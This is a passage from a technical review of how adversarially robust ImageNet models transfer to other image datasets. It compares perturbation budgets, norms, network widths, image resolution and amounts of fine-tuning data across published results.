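Terzi and colleagues found large losses on birds, dogs and cars, but they tested only one robust ImageNet model, trained at ε = 3. Salman and colleagues tried nine budgets and found that many of the losses at ε = 3 disappear at smaller budgets, while the largest gains need a budget of about 3.

### Accuracy at each budget

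The table shows their fixed-feature results for ResNet-50. The third column gives the robust model that did best on each dataset.

| Target | Standard | Best robust model | Robust, ε = 3 | Change at ε = 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% (ε = 3) | 79.43% | +21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% (ε = 3) | 94.77% | +15.2 |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 41.83% (ε = 1) | 39.32% | +2.1 |
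| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 91.07% (ε = 1) | 87.43% | −1.5 |
| Cars | 44.52% | 47.28% (ε = 0.5) | 40.34% | −4.2 |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 91.26% (ε = 0.1) | 86.49% | −4.8 |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 54.82% (ε = 0.01) | 49.30% | −5.4 |
| Food-101 | 65.49% | 65.95% (ε = 0.05) | 58.90% | −6.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 82.51% (ε = 0.05) | 75.42% | −6.8 |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.27% (ε = 0.03) | 82.54% | −8.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 68.14% | 70.21% (ε = 0.01) | 59.59% | −8.6 |
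| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 49.19% (ε = 0.1) | 37.10% | −11.3 |

At ε = 3, the robust model does worse on nine of the twelve datasets, all of them made up of ordinary-sized photographs. The biggest losses are on birds, textures and pet breeds, with smaller losses on everyday objects, food, scenes, flowers and cars. Aircraft is the only dataset of ordinary-sized photographs on which the model still does better.

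Smaller budgets remove most of these losses but improve accuracy little. The best robust model gains less than a point on Birdsnap, Food-101, Pets, Caltech-256 and SUN397, and nothing on Flowers. Gains this small could be noise. Accuracy on Cars goes from 44.98% to 43.56% to 46.74% as ε rises from 0.01 to 0.03 to 0.05, and it is hard to see why such tiny changes in the budget would matter. The two-point gain on textures at ε = 0.01 is also doubtful, because ResNet-18 and WRN-50-2 both lose accuracy on that dataset at the same budget. The gain on Aircraft looks more reliable, because ResNet-18 and WRN-50-2 both peak there at ε = 0.5, with gains of 2.7 and 3.6 points.

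Averaged over the ten datasets other than CIFAR, the standard ResNet-50 scores 67.2%, and every robust model up to ε = 0.5 is within about 0.6 points of that. The average falls to 66.0% at ε = 1, 61.6% at ε = 3 and 58.1% at ε = 5. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises almost steadily, to 85.35% at ε = 0.1, 91.10% at ε = 0.5 and 94.77% at ε = 3, before falling slightly to 94.16% at ε = 5.

### The granularity hypothesis

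Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between a task's classes are. A large ε should hurt when classes differ only in small details, because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore small changes. Utrera and colleagues similarly guess, in a list of ideas for future work, that robust models may transfer slightly worse when the target labels are closely related.

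Salman and colleagues illustrate the idea with an artificial task in which a single pixel value determines the class. That value is 0 in one class and δ in the other, and all other values are 0, so the two images are exactly δ apart in the ℓ2 norm. A standard model's features should separate them however small δ is. A robust model learns to give nearly the same output for any two images less than ε apart, so its features barely distinguish the classes if δ is smaller than ε.

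Suppose two images differ in a single value by δ = 1, the largest difference possible. A model trained at ε = 0.1 can still distinguish them, but one trained at ε = 3 is trained not to respond to differences up to three times as large. If the images are only 32 pixels wide and are enlarged eightfold in each direction by copying each pixel into an 8×8 block, 64 values differ instead of one. The distance between the images grows to √64 = 8, well above the budget of 3. This is why Salman and colleagues expect enlarged CIFAR images to tolerate a large ε.

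The example assumes that a network will ignore in the target images what it learned to ignore in ImageNet photographs. Several studies show that adversarial training can make networks too insensitive. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the network's prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that networks trained on handwritten digits can become robust to perturbations large enough to change what the image shows.

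More recent evidence comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) added random noise to pictures from 16 datasets and found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to slight pixel changes. The fine-tuning can also greatly reduce accuracy on fine-grained tasks. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images drops from 20.1% to as little as 3.2% on Aircraft, from 52.1% to 15.2% on Cars and from 65.4% to 27.8% on Flowers, depending on the fine-tuning method and budget. These scores come from matching images to class names, without a new final layer. The fine-tuning used Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are only 64 pixels wide, so the low resolution may have caused part of the drop.

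But real classes are not as close together as those in the one-pixel example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. Excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212 in CIFAR-10 and 0.180 in a subset of ImageNet, or about 54 and 46 brightness levels out of 255. The largest ℓ∞ budget Salman and colleagues used is 8 levels. Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate on the data and robust at ε. So the loss of accuracy in robust models must come from the way networks currently learn, not from the data. None of their four datasets is fine-grained, but photographs of different bird species usually also differ a great deal in pose,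 lighting and background.

The hypothesis is more realistic if it concerns the details that separate the classes rather than the distance between whole photographs. Suppose two bird species differ in a marking that covers 10×10 pixels, and each of its 300 values differs by 0.15, or 38 brightness levels. Replacing one species' marking with the other's requires a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.15 × √300 ≈ 2.6. At ε = 3 the attacker can make this change, so the network learns not to rely on the marking, even though a person can easily see it. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can barely change the marking.

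Even this version does not explain the order of the datasets. Aircraft does best with a budget of 1 and still gains at ε = 3, although its nearly identical airliners should make it one of the most sensitive datasets. Caltech-256 contains everyday objects that are much easier to tell apart, but its best budget is 0.05 and it loses almost seven points at ε = 3. One possible reason is overlap with ImageNet. A model that is 13 points worse at ImageNet is probably worse at recognising the pets and birds that ImageNet also contains. ImageNet does not distinguish between variants of the same airliner, so a standard model has less advantage to lose on Aircraft. The standard model's accuracy on Aircraft is also only 37%, which suggests that its features capture few of the relevant details.

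### Shrinking every image to 32×32

To test their hypothesis, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve datasets to the size of CIFAR images, enlarged them again and repeated the experiment. This removed most of the detail but kept the subjects and labels the same. The table shows the ResNet-50 results with fixed features.

| Target | Change at ε = 3, original images (points) | Standard, shrunken images | Robust (ε = 3), shrunken images | Change, shrunken images (points) |
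|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | −1.5 | 56.55% | 78.86% | +22.3 |
| Caltech-256 | −6.8 | 42.73% | 59.79% | +17.1 |
| Pets | −8.4 | 53.98% | 69.43% | +15.5 |
| Aircraft | +2.1 | 15.87% | 28.59% | +12.7 |
| Flowers | −4.8 | 66.65% | 78.31% | +11.7 |
| Cars | −4.2 | 13.16% | 24.19% | +11.0 |
| SUN397 | −5.4 | 23.62% | 33.90% | +10.3 |
| Food-101 | −6.6 | 36.46% | 46.45% | +10.0 |
| Birdsnap | −11.3 | 13.85% | 22.98% | +9.1 |
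| DTD (textures) | −8.6 | 41.28% | 43.83% | +2.6 |

With images shrunk to 32×32, the robust model wins on all ten datasets, including the nine on which it lost before. The best budget is 1, 3 or 5 for every dataset. The CIFAR results serve as a check because those images are already 32×32, so shrinking should change nothing. The ResNet-50 scores on CIFAR are within 0.12 points of the originals at every budget.

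Shrinking the images turns the robust model's losses into gains without changing the subjects or labels. This is the clearest evidence that image detail matters, and it limits how much Terzi and colleagues' distance account can explain. But shrinking also makes the images look less like ImageNet photographs, so a distance measure that includes sharpness could still fit the results.

The result is weaker evidence about granularity in the sense of the one-pixel example. Salman and colleagues describe the procedure as a way to calibrate the granularity of the datasets, reasoning that enlarging low-resolution images makes their classes easier to separate. This works for CIFAR, whose images have to be enlarged anyway, but the photographs in Pets were already large. If shrinking averages blocks of pixels and enlarging copies the averages back, two photographs can end up closer together but never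 further apart. The classes are therefore no better separated than before, and a hypothesis about distances between images gives no reason for the best ε to rise. The procedure does remove fine details, so both models have to rely on coarse ones.

Both models also do much worse on the shrunken images. On Pets, the standard model falls by 36.9 points and the robust one by 13.1. On Birdsnap, they fall by 34.5 and 14.1 points. The robust model overtakes the standard one because it loses less, but on both datasets it still scores far lower on shrunken images than either model does on sharp ones.

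When Utrera and colleagues removed fine detail from Caltech-101, the robust model led by only 4.6 points, whether they shrank the images or filtered them, compared with 22 points in the frozen-feature experiment. The lead was probably smaller mainly because they retrained the last three blocks, which let the standard network adapt to the blurred images. When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network on shrunken Caltech-101 images, the robust model's lead at ε = 3 was 3.7 points.

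### Better features, or more tolerance of blur?

ImageNet photographs are mostly sharp, and a standard network learns to use their fine details. Enlarged 32×32 pictures lack those details, so the network's features become unreliable. A robust network has learned to depend less on fine details, so its features are more reliable on these pictures. This would explain the results even if robust features are not better in general.

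Studies of spatial frequency support this. An image can be split into patterns that repeat slowly across it (low frequencies) and patterns that repeat quickly (high frequencies). Blurring removes the high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had much the same effect as filtering out high frequencies before the image reaches the network. It made the network more resistant to high-frequency corruptions and less resistant to low-frequency ones. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) likewise found that adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies.

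A 32-pixel-wide image can hold at most 16 cycles of light and dark, while a 224-pixel-wide image can hold 112. Shrinking an image from 224 to 32 pixels therefore removes the upper six-sevenths of the frequency range in each direction. A network that relies mainly on the lowest seventh will lose less.

The training procedure may have made the blur worse. Salman and colleagues' published code takes a random crop of each training image and enlarges it to 224×224. By default, the crop can be as small as 8% of the image, which for a 32×32 picture is a patch of about 9×9 pixels. Such a patch is enlarged 25-fold, whereas test pictures are enlarged only eightfold, so the new final layer often learns from pictures much blurrier than those it is tested on. This would hurt a network whose features change a lot with blur, and it might help explain why the standard models did so badly on CIFAR in these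 experiments. Kornblith and colleagues, who used no random crops, got much higher scores.

The results with full retraining also fit this explanation. If a standard network mainly needs to be adapted to blurred images, retraining all its layers should remove most of the robust network's lead. On shrunken Pets images, the robust network's 15-point lead at ε = 3 becomes a deficit of half a point (81.87% against 82.34%), and on shrunken Birdsnap images, its 9-point lead also becomes a deficit of about half a point. But retraining reduces most differences between pretrained networks, whatever their cause, and some gains remain. On CIFAR-10, the robust ResNet-50 at ε = 3 is still about a point more accurate after retraining, which is a third of the standard model's remaining errors. Tolerance of blur probably explains most of the very large fixed-feature gains, but it is less clear that it explains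 the small gains that remain after retraining.

To settle the question, researchers would need a network that tolerates blur but isn't robust. Xu and colleagues came close when they blurred or rescaled ImageNet photographs during ordinary training, which improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 but reduced robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that the two properties can largely be separated. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept only a chosen band of frequencies intact. Pushing networks towards low frequencies this way greatly changed their reliance on those frequencies but made them only modestly more robust. The study examined why networks that imitate activity in the human visual cortex resist attacks, and did not address transfer, but its method could supply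 the missing comparison.

A good experiment would transfer three models with the same architecture: a standard one, a robust one, and one trained without attacks on a mix of sharp and blurred photographs. It would test all three on the same target pictures at several resolutions. If the blur-trained model matched the robust one on the blurry, low-resolution pictures, tolerance of blur would be enough to explain the gain. If the robust model still did better, its features would have some other advantage.

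The experiment should also vary the labels while keeping the images sharp. Aircraft photographs, for example, can be sorted by manufacturer or by exact variant. If the fineness of the labels matters, a large ε should do less harm when the task is to name the manufacturer. If only sharpness matters, the best ε should be about the same for both tasks. Existing results slightly support the sharpness explanation, because models trained with a large ε transfer badly to Caltech-256 even though its classes are broad. However, Caltech-256 overlaps with ImageNet, which makes this result hard to interpret.

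When the target images are blurred, which explanation is right matters in practice mainly because of the computation required. Training on blurred photographs takes about as much computation as ordinary training, while adversarial training takes several times as much.

### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

Utrera and colleagues conclude that models trained with an ℓ2 constraint transfer better than those trained with an ℓ∞ one. With 3,200 target images and three retrained blocks, their ℓ2 model (ε = 3) beat both of their ℓ∞ models (4/255 and 8/255) on all six datasets. Its lead over the better ℓ∞ model was small on most of them, such as 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN. The comparison covers only one ℓ2 budget, which falls between the two ℓ∞ budgets in strength, judging by ImageNet accuracy (57.90% for the ℓ2 model, 62.42% and 47.91% for the ℓ∞ models), so an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 might have done just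 as well.

Salman and colleagues tested more budgets. The two norms measure different things, so the fairest way to pair their budgets is by how much each reduces ImageNet accuracy. The table does this for ResNet-50 with fixed features.

| ℓ2 budget | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ budget | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.80% | 79.61% / 57.94% | 0 | 75.80% | 78.16% / 55.57% |
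| 0.5 | 73.16% | 91.10% / 74.18% | 0.5/255 | 73.73% | 90.55% / 72.89% |
| 1 | 70.43% | 92.86% / 77.14% | 2/255 | 69.10% | 92.74% / 76.22% |
| 3 | 62.83% | 94.77% / 79.43% | 4/255 | 63.86% | 93.35% / 77.17% |
| 5 | 56.13% | 94.16% / 78.20% | 8/255 | 54.53% | 93.68% / 76.70% |

Scores in the ℓ2 experiments are slightly higher in every row, including the first, which shows the standard model. That model is trained without perturbation, so the norm can't explain the difference, and the two sets of experiments evidently differed in some other way. The best gains over the standard model from the same set are almost identical, at 15.2 points with ℓ2 and 15.5 with ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and 21.5 and 21.6 points on CIFAR-100. With full retraining, the gains are within about a tenth of a point of each other. On CIFAR, the strength of the perturbation therefore matters much more than the norm. Salman and colleagues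 report no ℓ∞ results for the other ten datasets.

Utrera and colleagues recommend a smaller ε for CIFAR than for their other targets, while Salman and colleagues find that CIFAR needs a larger one than theirs, because the two groups compare CIFAR with different kinds of images. Utrera and colleagues' other targets are mostly digits and characters. Going from ε = 4/255 to 8/255 lowers their CIFAR-100 accuracy from 55.8% to 51.3% but raises accuracy on house numbers from 81.6% to 84.4%. The ε they recommend for CIFAR, 4/255, is still large by Salman and colleagues' standards. Salman and colleagues compare CIFAR with large photographs, which do best at ε = 1 or below.

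Across these results, the best perturbation budget is lowest for large photographs, around ε = 3 or 4/255 for CIFAR, and higher for house numbers and Japanese characters. Resolution can't explain the difference between CIFAR and house numbers, because their images are the same size. Utrera and colleagues suggest that a large perturbation destroys low-level features from ImageNet that help separate CIFAR's classes. Digits may need fewer of these features because they are simple shapes.

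### Choosing a budget

For fixed features, the sharpness of the target images is the best guide to ε:

- If the images are small or blurred and have to be enlarged, start with an ℓ2 budget of 3 or an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.
- If they are sharp photographs, start with the standard model and try ℓ2 budgets from 0.05 to 1. Expect little or no gain on subjects that ImageNet already covers, such as pets and birds.
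- If one model has to serve many unknown tasks, ε = 0.5 is a reasonable compromise. For ResNet-50, it costs 2.6 points on ImageNet and almost nothing on average across the ten datasets of larger images, but gains 11.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.2 on CIFAR-100.

The final choice of ε should depend on accuracy on held-out validation images, since the best value varies even among similar datasets. It also helps to check a downloaded model's ImageNet accuracy, because models trained with the same ε can differ in accuracy. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the ResNet-50 that Utrera and colleagues used is about five points less accurate on ImageNet than the one from Salman and colleagues, probably because it was trained against stronger attacks.

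Large budgets also look risky for tasks other than classification. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s for object detection and segmentation, which labels every pixel. Performance on clean images fell as ε rose from 0.1 to 5, though less steeply than on ImageNet.

The choice of ε is different for people who also use adversarial training on the target task so that the final model resists attacks. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) studies this case, starting from standard models. Even a small ε during fine-tuning often left clean accuracy well below that of ordinary fine-tuning, sometimes so low that the transfer had effectively failed. Varying ε during fine-tuning gave consistently better results than keeping it fixed. A budget that is harmless in pretraining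 may therefore do damage in fine-tuning, where the network has far fewer images to learn from.

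## Network width, architecture and scale

Salman and colleagues also found that standard networks stop improving at transfer as they get wider, while robust ones keep improving. If that is right, robust pretraining should become more worthwhile as networks grow. But the contrast depends heavily on a single standard network whose results look odd.

### What happens as networks get wider

The comparison uses ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4, which have the same number of layers. In the middle layer of each block, WRN-50-2 has twice as many channels as ResNet-50, and WRN-50-4 has four times as many. This increases the number of weights from about 26 million to 69 million and 223 million, respectively. All three networks produce 2,048 features, so the new final layer has the same number of inputs in each.

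The table shows target accuracy for CIFAR-100, for the fine-grained Birdsnap dataset and averaged over all twelve datasets.

| Transfer | Target | Pretraining | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | CIFAR-100 | Standard | 57.94% | 60.14% | 57.68% |
| | | ε = 3 | 79.43% | 80.61% | 81.08% |
| | Birdsnap | Standard | 48.35% | 47.54% | 45.45% |
| | | ε = 3 | 37.10% | 38.23% | 39.91% |
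| | Average of 12 | Standard | 67.4% | 68.3% | 67.1% |
| | | ε = 3 | 65.9% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Full network | CIFAR-100 | Standard | 85.02% | 85.47% | 85.99% |
| | | ε = 3 | 87.26% | 87.98% | 88.83% |
| | Birdsnap | Standard | 73.38% | 74.87% | 75.71% |
| | | ε = 3 | 71.71% | 73.15% | 75.25% |
| | Average of 12 | Standard | 85.4% | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| | | ε = 3 | 83.6% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

With fixed features, each increase in width improves the accuracy of robust models trained at ε = 3 on all twelve datasets. Among standard models, WRN-50-2 beats ResNet-50 on eleven of the twelve, but WRN-50-4 does worse than WRN-50-2 on ten.

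With full retraining, the plateau mostly disappears. Among the standard networks, WRN-50-4 beats WRN-50-2 on nine datasets, and Aircraft is the only dataset where it does worse by more than about a tenth of a point. The robust networks still benefit more from width. Going from ResNet-50 to WRN-50-4 adds an average of 2.4 points for the robust networks at ε = 3 and 1.0 points for the standard networks.

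Part of this difference is expected under the accuracy view. The same increase in width adds 6.8 points of ImageNet accuracy at ε = 3 but only 2.1 points for the standard networks, and among networks with the same ε, the more accurate ones usually transfer better. The ImageNet gain is probably larger at ε = 3 because adversarial training makes a network fit many altered versions of each photograph, which takes more capacity than fitting the photograph alone.

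Extra width reduces the disadvantage of a large perturbation budget on Birdsnap but doesn't eliminate it. At ε = 3, the robust network's deficit relative to the standard network shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.5 with fixed features, and from 1.7 to 0.5 with full retraining.

*Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues, 2014) found that the effect of network width on transfer depended on the task, although Salman and colleagues describe it as showing that width hurts transfer and present the plateau as confirmation. Azizpour and colleagues trained three versions of AlexNet, an early image network, with 14, 29 and 59 million weights, and compared them with OverFeat, which has 138 million. OverFeat did best on several tasks close to ImageNet, including classifying objects, indoor scenes and pet breeds. It did worse on retrieval tasks, such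 as finding other pictures of the same building by comparing features directly, without training a classifier. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that a very wide network specialises too much in its source task.

None of the twelve datasets in the 2020 study is a retrieval task, so the two results neither conflict with nor confirm each other. OverFeat also has an extra convolutional layer and different filter sizes, so width wasn't the only difference.

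### The odd results for WRN-50-4

The fixed-feature plateau depends on the standard WRN-50-4, which transfers much worse than the same network trained at ε = 0.01, although the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The other networks show no such gap:

| Change from ε = 0 to ε = 0.01 (points) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
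| CIFAR-10, fixed features | −1.6 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +10.1 |
| CIFAR-100, fixed features | −0.7 | +2.1 | −0.6 | +15.2 |
| Average of the other ten, fixed features | −0.1 | +0.5 | −1.1 | +3.2 |
| Average of all twelve, full network | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

On CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 needs a budget of more than 0.25 to match WRN-50-4 at ε = 0.01.

Luck in the transfer step is unlikely to explain the jump for WRN-50-4, because the model improves on eleven of the twelve datasets. Luck in the original ImageNet training could explain it, but the effect would have to be very large. The jump is more than six times the 2.4-point difference between the two fixed-feature scores that Salman and colleagues give for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

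It is unclear which WRN-50-4 networks are unusual. The CIFAR-100 accuracy of the robust ones rises steadily from 72.9% at ε = 0.01 to 81.1% at ε = 3, while the standard one reaches 57.7%, 15 points below the bottom of that range, so it looks like the outlier. But 57.7% is close to ResNet-50's 57.9%, so compared with other architectures, the standard WRN-50-4 looks normal and the ones trained with very small ε look surprisingly good.

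A difference in training settings between the standard and robust WRN-50-4 models would explain both observations. Kornblith and colleagues found that choices such as label smoothing have a large effect on fixed-feature transfer but little on full-network transfer or ImageNet accuracy, and these results follow the same pattern.

This is an inference from the published scores, and Salman and colleagues state that they trained all their networks the same way, for 90 passes through ImageNet with the same learning rates. The first version of their paper, from July 2020, weakly suggests that the networks were not all trained together. It lists the ImageNet accuracy of WRN-50-4 only for budgets of 0, 1 and 3, although its main results include transfer scores for smaller budgets. They may have trained the small-budget networks later, but that wouldn't mean they used different settings.

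The effect could also be real. A very wide standard network might specialise too much in ImageNet, as Azizpour and colleagues suggest, and training with tiny adversarial perturbations might prevent this. If so, WRN-50-2 should show some of the same benefit, but its average transfer accuracy falls slightly at ε = 0.01.

### How much depends on this network

Excluding WRN-50-4, there is little evidence that robust networks benefit more from width than standard networks do when the features are fixed. Going from ResNet-50 to WRN-50-2 raises average accuracy by 0.8 points for standard networks and 1.0 points for robust networks at ε = 3.

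Leaving it out also weakens the case for robust pretraining on ordinary photographs. The table compares the best robust network with the best standard network on each dataset, using the published scores for individual networks.

| Average lead of the best robust network (points) | All four networks | Without WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets other than CIFAR, fixed features | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Ten datasets other than CIFAR, full network | 0.6 | 0.3 |
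| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fixed features | 17.6 | 17.2 |

Even the remaining 0.8 points may be an overestimate, because there are still nine times as many robust networks as standard ones to choose from. The large gains on CIFAR, by contrast, hardly depend on WRN-50-4.

The networks that transfer best to ordinary photographs are also barely robust. On eight of the ten datasets other than CIFAR, the best fixed-feature result comes from a WRN-50-4 trained with an ε of 0.05 or less. These networks are about as accurate on ImageNet as the standard WRN-50-4, so the results don't show that a less accurate network can transfer better.

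There seems to be no published replication of the width result. A good replication would train several standard WRN-50-4s and several at ε = 0.01, using the same code and settings, and compare them on CIFAR-100. If the new standard networks scored about 73%, the plateau would disappear, along with most of the apparent benefit of tiny budgets. If the new standard networks scored about 58%, training with tiny perturbations would be a way to improve a wide network's features without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a public collection of the study's networks, includes the WRN-50-4 trained at ε = 0.01, so other researchers can repeat the transfer step for that network.

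### Vision transformers and ConvNeXts

Newer image models include vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Swin is a variant that mostly compares nearby patches, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers.

Robust versions of these networks can be much more accurate than the robust ResNets of 2020. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a robust ConvNeXt-L with 198 million weights. It correctly classifies 78.8% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and 60.1% when a standard set of attacks alters them. Its accuracy on the unaltered photographs is similar to that of the standard ResNets in the 2020 study, even allowing for a sampling error of two or three points, and well above the 63.9% of that study's robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞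 budget of 4/255.

Differences in training also contributed to the improvement. The robust ConvNeXt-L was trained for 300 passes through the data with strong augmentation, while Salman and colleagues used 90. If accuracy predicts transfer among networks with similar robustness, as it did for the six architectures trained at ε = 3, the new robust networks should transfer better than the old ones. But standard networks have improved too, so we can't infer from this whether a robust ConvNeXt transfers better than a standard one.

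Newer training methods make it harder to compare robust networks fairly with standard ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) replaced the first layers of ViTs and ConvNeXts with a small stack of convolutional layers and started the rest of each network from ordinary pretrained weights. It then trained the best designs normally before training them adversarially. Salman and colleagues, by contrast, trained every network from scratch. A robust network that starts from a standard one has had more training, so a fair test would give the standard network the same amount of extra training on unaltered photographs.

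There seems to be no published comparison of clean transfer accuracy between robust and standard ViTs, Swins or ConvNeXts with the same architecture, data and amount of training. Pretrained networks suitable for such a comparison may already exist. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* uses both robust and standard pretrained networks, including ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 models, but it studies how to make the final model robust, which is a different problem.

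A useful comparison would include several values of ε, since a single large value could make robust pretraining look bad on birds and good on CIFAR. It would also include more than one pretraining run at each value, because a single unusual network could distort the results, as may have happened with WRN-50-4.

### Adversarial training on larger datasets

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) provides the most encouraging evidence from larger-scale training. It introduces ΔCLIP, a version of CLIP pretrained adversarially on a large, varied collection of images. The paper reports that ΔCLIP matches or beats two standard models, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, on unaltered images across a broad range of tasks.

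Adversarial training applied to CLIP after ordinary pretraining has done much worse. *Double Visual Defense* compares ΔCLIP with two models that other researchers made by adversarially fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP. Their accuracy fell by about 50 and 45 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, and by about 30 points on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The paper attributes these drops to overfitting to ImageNet, caused by the narrow range of images used in the fine-tuning.

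If they are right, the large losses on aircraft, cars and flowers that other researchers found after adversarially fine-tuning CLIP on Tiny ImageNet may also come partly from the choice of images rather than from robustness itself. But ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned models both in the variety of its data and in being trained adversarially from the pretraining stage onwards, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

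Comparing ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP also doesn't show that robustness improved accuracy on unaltered images. OpenAI never released CLIP's training images, so ΔCLIP can't have been trained on the same data. Better data or a larger network could make up for accuracy lost to adversarial training. To measure the effect of robustness, researchers would have to train a second model with ΔCLIP's architecture on ΔCLIP's data for the same length of time, but without perturbations.

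The tests also differ from fixed-feature transfer because they match images to class names without training a new final layer. A model may score poorly because it matches images to words poorly, even if its image features would support an accurate linear classifier. Training a new final layer on both ΔCLIP and a matched standard model would show whether the robust model has better features.

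## Frozen features, retraining and the number of labelled images

How much a pretrained network helps depends on how much training on the target task changes it. Freezing the features preserves all their strengths and weaknesses. If every weight can change and there are plenty of labelled images, networks with different pretraining should end up performing similarly. Salman and colleagues found average gains from robust pretraining of 5.2 points with frozen features and 0.75 with full retraining, which are consistent with this, but they always used each dataset's full training set. Utrera and colleagues also varied the number of images.

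### Why the starting point matters less

Consider a single weight that starts at w₀. Suppose that n target images on their own would set it to ŵ, and that a penalty of strength k holds it near its starting value. Minimising n(w − ŵ)² + k(w − w₀)² gives

w = (n·ŵ + k·w₀) / (n + k)

With k = 100 and 100 images, the starting value and the images count equally. With 10,000 images, the starting value counts for about 1%. Freezing the weight is like making k infinite, so no number of images can change it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, but taking a limited number of small steps also tends to keep the weight near its starting value.

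More images should shrink the gap between two pretrained networks only if retraining can change the pretrained weights. Likewise, in the linear model from Deng and colleagues, more target images reduce the error from the final layer but not the error from the frozen representation. This would explain how a robust model could still lead by 21 points on CIFAR-100 when the new layer was trained on all 50,000 training images.

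A gap can also shrink just because both models are running out of errors to fix. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021), which is about pretraining on computer-generated images, models the error after fine-tuning as proportional to

(n^−α + γ) · s^−β

where n is the number of pretraining images, s is the number of fine-tuning images, and α, β and γ are constants. Under this formula, better pretraining removes the same share of the errors at every s. A gap between 40% and 30% error becomes a gap between 4% and 3%. So it is worth looking at the share of errors removed as well as the gap in points.

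### From 100 images to the full dataset

Utrera and colleagues transferred one standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones to their six target datasets, retraining 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks along with the final layer. For each combination they used ten training set sizes, which doubled from 100 to 25,600 images and ended with the full set. Every subset had at least one image from each class. They ran the small subsets with 20 random seeds and the full datasets once. They report fine-tuning 14,400 models in total, but the seed counts in their appendix add up to about 12,600.

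The table shows accuracy after retraining three blocks. Each cell lists the accuracies of the standard model, the robust model (ℓ2 budget of 3) and a network trained from random weights, in that order.

| Target | 100 images | 1,600 images | 12,800 images | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5 / 37.9 / 19.1 | 62.1 / 77.8 / 19.6 | 88.7 / 92.9 / 92.4 | 95.3 / 96.0 / 96.5 |
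| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 34.3 / 51.8 / 12.4 | 74.1 / 85.0 / 30.1 | 94.3 / 96.2 / 95.7 | 98.1 / 98.4 / 99.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 68.7 / 83.8 / 12.8 | 94.5 / 97.1 / 85.6 | 98.5 / 99.1 / 99.3 | 99.2 / 99.4 / 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 66.1 / 71.8 / 19.9 | 85.4 / 87.6 / 78.1 | 91.6 / 92.1 / 90.3 | 94.5 / 94.7 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 / 51.9 / 12.3 | 79.7 / 83.8 / 31.0 | 92.0 / 93.2 / 81.2 | 95.4 / 95.9 / 94.1 |
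| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 / 8.5 / 1.3 | 37.9 / 45.6 / 5.1 | 69.9 / 71.6 / 52.3 | 78.5 / 79.2 / 79.4 |

Across ten training-set sizes and six datasets, the robust model beats the standard one in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception is Fashion-MNIST with 25,600 images, where the robust model scores 93.24% and the standard one 93.42%. With the full datasets, the robust model leads by less than a percentage point on all six.

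The lead sometimes grows before it shrinks as the number of labelled images increases. On SVHN it grows from 14.4 points with 100 images to 24.7 with 400, and then shrinks. On CIFAR-100 it peaks at 7.8 points with 1,600 images. With 100 images, CIFAR-100 has exactly one image per class, which is too few for either model to do well.

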